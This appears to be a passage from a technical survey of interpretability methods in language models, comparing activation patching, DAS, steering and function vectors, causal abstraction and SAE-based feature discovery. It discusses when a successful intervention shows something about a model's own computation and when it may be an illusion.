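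They also found misleading directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's weight edits closely resembled patches along such directions. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing did not find them.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test would also reject unit 3 in the small network. Removing the ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), from the unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so it keeps only 20% of the effect.

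That calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length of about 0.45, whereas an ordinary patch uses a direction of length one. At length one, the output is 5 for both unit 3's direction and the illusory direction. The test cannot distinguish them in this network because only one direction in its hidden layer affects the output. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, and in that model the test did give different results for the MLP and the residual stream. The objection is therefore weaker against the evidence from GPT-2 than against the toy example.

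The size of the effect in GPT-2 is a better reason for doubt. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing the answer, for example by lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference important for a single component, because several components often share a signal and three such effects together would reverse the answer.

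Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts. It trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so DAS may have learned only to insert one answer. This is a serious weakness, but the indirect-object experiment doesn't have it, because it used new names and sentence templates for testing.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment, patching the residual stream changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases, and patching the MLP did so in 4%. The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements, but they disagree about what to call the MLP result and how common such results are. Wu and colleagues consider it ordinary geometry that activations vary partly in directions that later layers ignore.

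Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel each other. They doubt that this is the usual explanation, because they expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. They recommend using DAS on the residual stream and confirming the result with other experiments.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

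To find out whether a test can recognise a pernicious divergence, researchers need cases where they know the answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". Each planted unit computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b),$$

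where $x$ is the input to a later MLP and $u$ is a chosen direction. They set the threshold $b$ just above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any test prompt. If that value is 4 and $b$ is 4.2, the unit stays at zero until an intervention pushes the reading above 4.2.

They repeated each successful intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They could then score any detector by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

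The obvious detector measures how far the edited activation is from the nearest natural one. On the "he" or "she" task, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. The same is true in Makelov and colleagues' network, where the genuine patch, (1, 0, 5), is 2.83 from the nearest natural activation and the illusory patch, (3, 2, 1), is 2.45 away.

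Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. Their measure, hidden-pathway contribution (HPC), limits each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. It then compares the logit difference $LD$ before and after:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{limited}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}.$$

HPC is 1 if, for example, the intervention gives a logit difference of 3, the limits reduce it to 0.5, and the typical natural value is 2.5. The table shows results for "he" or "she" in the two largest models. For the last column, the researchers first moved each layer's activations to a region fitted to similar natural activations.

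| Model and planted pathway | Distance from natural activations | HPC | HPC after moving activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, new silent units | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, spread over 64 neurons | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B, every neuron in its natural range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new silent units | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, spread over 64 neurons | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
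| Qwen2.5-7B, every neuron in its natural range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

HPC works when at least some neurons leave their natural range. It is almost guaranteed to work for the new silent units, because limiting them to zero nearly repeats the step that defined the right answer. HPC often fails when only the combination of values is unnatural. For example, two neurons may each vary between 0 and 1 but never both be high on a real prompt. Setting both to 0.9 passes a check of each neuron separately, just as (5, 5) passes a check of each coordinate in the circle. Moving the activations to a natural region first helps in some models, but no detector worked reliably for this kind of pathway in Qwen2.5-7B on "he" or "she".

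HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention. It can overestimate how much a decision depends on unusual activity if the limits cause later layers to compensate.

### Training finds the shortcuts

DAS is more at risk than an ordinary patch of producing states the model couldn't reach by itself, because it searches for any direction that changes the answer. Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways whose activity was visible in single neurons. Those pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81–100% of DAS's successes on "he" or "she". On "is" or "are", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. High accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that DAS has found the model's own mechanism.

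They reduced the problem in GPT-2 by penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training. On the "he" or "she" task, DAS's success rate fell slightly, from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways dropped from nearly all to under 5%. This penalty targets pernicious divergence more directly than the one Grant and colleagues proposed, because it doesn't apply to changes that have no effect on later layers. The penalty helped little when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

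Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the four models without planting any. At most 0.8% of successful interventions by the standard methods, including ordinary DAS, had an HPC above 1. When they prevented DAS from using the main direction of variation or the direction it had found before, still none of its 2,232 successful interventions in Pythia-6.9B had an HPC above 1. The real signal seems to extend beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

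Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on "is" or "are" had an HPC above 1. Nobody knows whether these are real cases of the wrong mechanism, because there were no planted pathways to switch off.

The low rates elsewhere are good evidence that the interventions don't often rely on pushing single neurons outside their natural range, but not that they avoid unusual combinations of activations. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when single neurons left their range, and at most 2.6% when none did. The results also don't settle the dispute over MLPs, because Liu and Chen intervened only on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions.

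### Can a prompt produce a steered state?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, adding a steering vector almost never produces an activation that some prompt would also produce. There are only countably many prompts, so a shifted activation almost certainly misses every activation they can produce. The proof covers vectors computed as differences between average activations. If someone chooses a vector to match another prompt's activation exactly, the two runs almost surely differ again at the next token.

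This proof is a good reason not to assume that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. It is weaker evidence that steering misrepresents the model, because it applies to tiny shifts as well as large ones. An activation that no prompt produces exactly can still be so close to a natural one that both have the same effect on later layers.

Later layers may also correct some unnatural activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as natural ones. At the layers where the two were easiest to distinguish, the researchers could still tell them apart almost perfectly, because natural activations usually grow in length as they pass through a layer, while artificial ones tend to shrink. After more layers, the artificial activations grew at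 nearly the natural rate. The researchers conclude that the model moves them towards more natural regions, which they call basins.

On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at a single token into a basin associated with refusal was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. Finlayson and colleagues also chose a separate steering strength for each activation so that the activation would land in the basin for Chinese. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than a fixed strength.

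Later layers can correct a modest edit, which makes it less likely to produce nonsense. But the edit may still not work through the usual mechanism, because it could activate a normally inactive pathway before those layers correct it.

The path of an edit matters as well as its size. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model whose predictions followed a bell curve centred on 300. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for a centre of 700 moved the centre through 500, but the predictions there were spread too widely. Following the curved path of the natural activations kept the spread close to its usual width. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found a similar advantage for curved paths on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trained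 a separate model on natural activations and used it to move steered activations back towards them, which avoids having to specify their shape in advance.

### Which interventions are most exposed

The last column of the table shows how often successful interventions had an HPC above 1 in the unmodified models that Liu and Chen tested.

| Intervention | How it can create an unnatural state | Successes with HPC above 1 |
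|---|---|---|
| Whole residual-stream activation from a real run | Other tokens still come from a different prompt | 0% |
| One head's or MLP's output from a real run | Other components at the same token still come from a different prompt | Not tested |
| Subspace found by DAS | It combines parts of two activations, and training can favour a shortcut | Up to 0.8%, or about 30% for restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B on "is" or "are" |
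| Clamped SAE feature | The value may be outside its usual range, or unusual alongside the other features | Not tested |
| Added mean-difference vector | The activation moves further from its natural value as strength increases | Up to 0.2% |

Copying a whole activation is the safest of these edits, because the activation did occur at that layer in a real run. Patching a single component preserves less of the original state, since it combines that component's output with the rest of the state from another run. Clamping a feature to zero or to a value within its usual range should be less risky than clamping it far above that range, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration.

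The low rate for mean-difference vectors is more surprising, since Liu and Chen scaled them to as much as five times the natural difference. But they tested only choices between two words, and HPC counts only interventions that gave the intended answer. A vector could pass this test and still damage a whole letter. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that a model's later layers process an activation less reliably the further it moves from natural ones. The loss of fluency at high strengths fits that assumption, but a fluent letter could still have come from a hidden pathway.

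## What a successful intervention shows about the model's own computation

Suppose a steering vector makes a model's letters formal, leaves them fluent and triggers no hidden pathway that anyone can detect. A researcher could draw three conclusions from this. The weakest is that the edit changes the output. A stronger one is that the direction is specific to formality, so steering vectors of the same size in other directions don't have the same effect. The strongest is that the model itself uses this state, meaning that it produces the same internal value when it writes formally without steering, and that later layers use that value.

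Only the boldest conclusion is about the model's own computation. It is hard to test because nobody knows exactly what a model in a "formal" state should do next. The reward edit on Claude Opus 4.6 had this problem because erasing the reward would have produced the same odd numbers as turning it into a penalty. A cleaner test requires a task in which every internal value has a known consequence.

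### Changing a value and letting the model carry on

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) builds such a task from a walk among eight states. Each state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit, 0 or 1. A prompt gives the starting state and a list of moves, and the model writes down the state after every move. The order of the moves affects the hidden bit but not the visible part, so the model has to track the bit step by step. The task has two sets of rules, Q8 and D8, named after the mathematical groups behind them. Making a certain move twice restores the original state under D8 but flips the hidden bit under Q8.

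They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the task and then changed its record of the bit partway through a walk. If $s$ is the current state, $\tilde s$ is the same state with the bit flipped, and $\mu$ gives the average residual stream in a state, the edit to the residual stream $z$ at layer 12 is

$$\tilde z = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big).$$

Here $U$ is a set of 16 directions that separate the two values of the bit, and $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. The researchers call $U$ the register. They edited only the token that records the bit, and the written text still showed the old value.

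If the model uses the bit as a state, it should now apply the next move to the new value. On examples where the old and new values lead to different results, it did so 80% of the time under Q8 and 91% under D8. Edits of the same rank in random directions produced the new result about 2% of the time.

Shih and colleagues ran two further tests, both of which would have failed if the edit simply pushed the model towards a particular letter. First, they kept the edited state and swapped the next move for another. The model's prediction changed to fit the move in the prompt, matching it more often than the alternative by 57 percentage points under Q8 and 68 under D8. Next, they pasted in an activation from a real walk that had passed through the counterfactual state but continued with a different result. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases under Q8 and 90% under D8, and the pasted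 walk's continuation in the rest.

The core result was even stronger in Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%. It was weaker when Qwen wrote its own record of the walk instead of reading a correct one. In this setting, the researchers edited only walks without an earlier mistake, and the next state followed the edit in 66% of cases under Q8 and 90% under D8. Q8 fell short of the 70% threshold for success that they had set in advance.

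This is strong evidence that the model keeps a state and uses it, but the case is an easy one. The researchers had trained the model to write the bit as a letter and read it back, so changing the internal record of that letter is much like changing the letter itself. A model that saw the same moves in training but wrote only the final state stayed at chance on the same test. The experiment shows what a real change of state looks like, but not how often ordinary models keep such states.

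### One clear route and one diffuse one

Shih and colleagues then looked for the connections through which later layers read the bit. They tested 38 candidates, mostly attention links into the position where the model predicts the next bit. For each, they measured selectivity, the share of predictions that follow the edited value minus the share that follow the original.

Under Q8, cutting one attention link in layer 22 lowered selectivity from 0.595 to 0.035, a drop of 94%, and restoring the link brought selectivity back. Cutting any other candidate lowered it by at most 15%. Under D8, the same link was again the most important, but cutting it lowered selectivity by only 24%. Cutting four links together lowered it by 68.7% on average. The researchers had chosen these four links before the final tests, in which cutting them lowered selectivity by 0.532, compared with a median of 0.055 for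 random sets of four links.

The edit worked better under D8, where the route was harder to find, so a model can use a state without having a simple circuit for it. A search that removed one component at a time would have found nearly the whole route under Q8 but missed most of it under D8. The researchers still needed a coarser kind of locating, since they had to know which token held the bit and choose a layer at which to change it. But they could support the claim that the model uses the bit before identifying any head or link.

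### A function vector with a similar result

Locating heads doesn't guarantee the stronger claim either. Function vectors can be differences between average activations, as in Nadaf's study, but the original method sums the average outputs of a few attention heads that interventions identified as important for the task. To build one for Q8, Shih and colleagues ranked the heads by how much each one's average change raised the probability of the correct next letter and kept the top five. They multiplied the resulting vector by eight and added it at layer 12.

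The function vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of 400 new examples, not far below the 80% for the register edit. The two edits differ as vectors, although they seem to do the same thing when judged by the output alone. The function vector was about 2.2 times as long as the register edit, and only 5.7–13.4% of its squared length lay in the register. The median cosine similarity between the two edits was 0.254.

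Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector isn't a direct write to the register, but it may still work partly through the register. The function vector is 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the cosine between them is 0.254, so its component in the edit's direction is about 0.56 times as long as the edit. The register's effect under Q8 also comes from a single direction, so a small share of a long vector could be enough. Removing the register component from the function vector and checking whether the rest still steers the model would settle whether the vector works partly through the register. Shih and colleagues allow that later layers could convert the vector into the register's format, or that the model may have a second register.

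### Pushes far larger than the natural change

In ordinary language tasks, no rule determines what a state should lead to, so Shih and colleagues tested a weaker prediction. If a function vector recreates the state in which the model normally does a task, copying in the model's real activation from that state should also work, and so should shifting the activation by no more than the natural difference.

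The two tasks were putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish with Llama 3.1 8B. The clean prompt had ten correct examples, and the corrupted prompt had the same words with the answers shuffled among the examples. The researchers used patching to locate three heads in Qwen and one in Llama. They used separate prompts to choose the layer and steering strength that worked best.

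The table shows how far each edit to the corrupted run moved the model towards the right answer on 64 new prompts. On its scale, 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect as copying in the clean activations at the last token in every remaining layer.

| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
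| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, scaled up to the vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions failed. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and at natural size they had almost no effect. So a vector made from the model's own activations, through heads that the researchers had located, can still work by making a much larger change than the model would ever produce at that point.

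The layer of the edit may explain part of this. The researchers added the vectors after block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama, but the heads that supplied them are all in later layers. At the edited layer, the model has probably not yet worked out the task at the last token, so the clean activation there would carry little information about it. Earlier tokens also still carry the shuffled examples. The result is therefore good evidence that the vector doesn't restore a natural state at that layer, but weaker evidence that it doesn't restore one that the model builds later or spreads over several tokens.

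The last three rows test whether the direction is specific. In Llama, only the right function vector had a clearly positive effect. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, so the Qwen result supports only the claim that the edit changes the output. Shih and colleagues warn against treating this as a general difference between the two models, because the task, layer and strength also differed.

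Another experiment tested whether the model converts an added vector into a lasting state of its own, by adding the vector at the usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the layers in between had converted it into something else, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, around blocks 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. At that depth, unrelated vectors could also affect the answer.

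In another test, the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and then to the other. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%. The effect of steering did not switch when the assignment did, so the vector wasn't supplying a general signal for "the correct answer" either.

### Whether a direction has one meaning

Many researchers interpret a successful steering vector as the model's representation of a concept because they accept the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt takes two parts of this hypothesis from a 2024 note by Chris Olah. The first is that a longer vector along a direction means more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present. The second is that adding two vectors combines their concepts, so the vectors for feedback and for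 informal writing should add up to a vector for informal feedback.

The vectors he trained violate both, because one switches between tasks as its strength changes and two others add up to a vector for an unrelated task.

Defenders of the hypothesis can object that these vectors are artificial because Hewitt trained them to behave this way. He replies that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than averages of activations, that an average of many activations is itself odd, and that anyone who finds some vectors more natural than others should define the difference. One measurable criterion, from the comparison by Shih and colleagues, is the size of the edit relative to the change between matched prompts. By that standard, their own function vectors were also very unnatural, even though they were made from averages in the usual way.

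Hewitt concedes that some directions may behave linearly, but given his examples, a researcher can't assume that adding a vector for brevity to one for formality will make letters short and formal. Testing several strengths and combinations takes little work once the vectors exist.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla looked more directly for the concepts inside steering vectors. He decomposed vectors for 950 concepts in a small version of Gemma 2 into SAE features and checked whether a feature for the intended concept was among the 20 largest. Across four steering methods and five layers, it was in at most 0.4% of cases, no more often than by chance. The features could be missing because of flaws in the SAE dictionaries rather than in the vectors. Even so, the success of such vectors isn't evidence that they work through the matching feature.

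### From correlation to effect

Researchers often choose features and heads by correlation and then intervene on them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate these steps. Pearl's ladder has three rungs, and evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the next. Their example is refusal:

1. **Association.** Can one predict from an activation whether the model will refuse? If so, refusal is readable at that layer.
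2. **Intervention.** Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? If so, the edit affects refusal on prompts like those tested.
3. **Counterfactual.** The model answered a particular harmful request. Would a certain change to its activations have made it refuse that request?

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) measures the gap between the first two rungs for SAE features. To see why the gap exists, suppose two entries of an activation always have the same value on ordinary prompts, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. A second model that used only the first entry would give the same data, so no statistic from ordinary prompts can show which entry the output depends on. The paper proves a general version of this for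 edits that move an activation in directions in which it doesn't naturally vary.

Researchers instead need to know the effect of the edit, which attribution patching estimates from the gradient when the edit is small. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate, averaged over prompts, with correlation-based scores on eleven tasks in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, Gemma completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish", at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that their discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked the example after seeing the results, but the averages are consistent with it. For features found by the same method, the median effect of a push was only 2.8–4.6% of what a linear probe implied.

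When Guo and colleagues removed single features, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. They counted a prediction of no change as wrong, so a score below 50% doesn't mean the probe did worse than guessing. Their probe read only the last token, where many of the features are never active, so it often predicted no change for a feature that mattered at an earlier token. Probes that read the average over all tokens avoided most of this problem but still exaggerated the effects.

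The gradient also helps with choosing features. When researchers shifted each feature by its highest observed value, the gradient ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons, the discovery score in three, and the probe in one. At five times that value, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most features. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum. At that size, a researcher has to run the edit to learn its effect.

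### The same prompt with one thing changed

Joshi and colleagues put necessity on the counterfactual rung, because claiming that a reply depended on certain heads means claiming what would have happened without them. They argue that activation patching shows only that an edit is sufficient to shift the output on average. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions. Joshi and colleagues consider this a practical step towards showing necessity, but say it doesn't rule out other pathways.

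To test a claim about a component, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one head removed and everything earlier unchanged. The new output is exactly what the model would have produced without that head. This makes a language model much easier to study than a patient, who cannot both take a drug and not take it. The same method doesn't work for a concept, because no one knows which set of numbers would amount to the same model being "more honest" on the same prompt. Even for a component, the researcher has to decide whether to let later heads compensate for the removal, and each choice measures a different effect.

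The register experiment comes closest to the third rung because its rules determine what the next state would have been if the bit had been 1 at a given point in a given walk. The researchers could check the model's prediction against that state. No comparable rules exist yet for formality or honesty.

Published claims are often worded more strongly than the evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence showed. In a typical case, a paper describes a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. The count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, but some researchers may use them more loosely, so it measures ambiguous wording rather than false results.

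Some researchers consider the stronger claims unnecessary as long as a vector passes every test that matters to its user. Joshi and colleagues answer that the user will eventually meet letters unlike those in the tests. Knowing why the vector works, and not just its score, gives the user a basis for predicting where it will stop working. Their point is strongest where failures are serious and test prompts can't cover the situations that matter.

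### When almost any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction, which researchers apply using distributed alignment search (DAS), directly tests the strongest claim, that the network implements a particular algorithm. Its weakness is the choice of map between the network and the algorithm. Standard DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any such restriction, practically every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different activations and that, for each output, every layer has an activation that produces it. An unrestricted map can then do the algorithm's computation in place of the network. It can identify the input from the activation, look up what the algorithm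 would answer after the intervention, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer.

The proof shows only that such maps exist in principle, and they could fail on new inputs. But the researchers also trained flexible maps for Pythia language models and tested them on new examples of the indirect-object task, using an algorithm that registers the order in which the two names appear. These maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose during training as the model got better at the task.

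That result is a reason to keep the map linear, but a linear map will miss anything a model represents along a curve, as some models seem to represent the days of the week. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model at least shows how much of a score comes from the map.

An intervention that uses a linear map can also succeed when the model doesn't perform the computation being tested. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked in Pythia 1B for an invented rule that "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" a plural one. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records gender and the second controls the verb, with positive values giving "are". A sentence about a man has the activation (−2, −1) and one about a woman has (2, −1), so the model continues both with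 "is". Copying the component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) from the woman's sentence into the man's adds (2, 2) and gives (0, 1). The model now writes "are", as the invented rule predicts, although it never uses gender to choose a verb.

The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described works in a similar way but relies on a direction that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Here, the model regularly uses the second coordinate for sentences with plural subjects. The edited activation may therefore be close to a natural one, so a search for off-distribution activations could miss the problem.

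The invented rule is harmless because nobody would propose it, but the researchers found the same pattern in a more plausible case, the digit carried in addition. Llama 3.1 8B answers 91 for 27 + 64. If one of its internal variables records whether to carry a one, copying "no carry" from another sum should turn 91 into 81. A rotation had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map, which can also stretch and skew two of the dimensions, found one. Yet when the researchers removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%.

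In their second check, which doesn't need an ablation, they moved activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, unedited sentences already lay in the region that produces their own answer. For the carried digit and the invented rule, the unedited prompts lay outside the regions that produce the changed answers, and the direction that separated the two groups of prompts was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. Together, the two checks are good evidence that the model doesn't add in this way, although other components could have compensated for the missing dimensions.

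### From each claim to the next

The table gives the strongest claim that each method supports by itself and the control that would allow a stronger one.

| Method | Rung | Strongest claim | Control for the next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, or a labelled SAE feature | Association | The activation varies with the concept | Change the activation and measure the output |
| Attribution patching | Intervention, estimated | A small edit here should change the output | Make the real edit at the intended strength |
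| Patching that restores an activation | Intervention | The activation is enough to shift the answer on these prompts | Remove it too, along with possible backups |
| Patching in both directions | Intervention | The activation is sufficient and the model needs it, on prompts like these | Set it to a new value and vary what the model must do next |
| Steering with an SAE feature or a neuron's output vector | Intervention | The direction changes behaviour at the tested strength | Try other directions of equal length, and several strengths |
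| Steering from a description in words | Intervention | The vector changes behaviour, whether or not the description is true of the model | Repeat the edit with a false or unrelated description |
| Function vector from located heads | Intervention | The vector changes the answer, sometimes more than other vectors of equal length | Try a push of natural size, and the clean activation at the same place |
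| DAS | Intervention | A subspace can play the part of the algorithm's variable | Remove the subspace, check where unedited activations lie, and repeat the search on an untrained model |
| Register edit in a task with known rules | Intervention, with counterfactuals that researchers can check | The model uses the value as a state in this task | Repeat it in ordinary text, with a model that nobody trained to write the state down |
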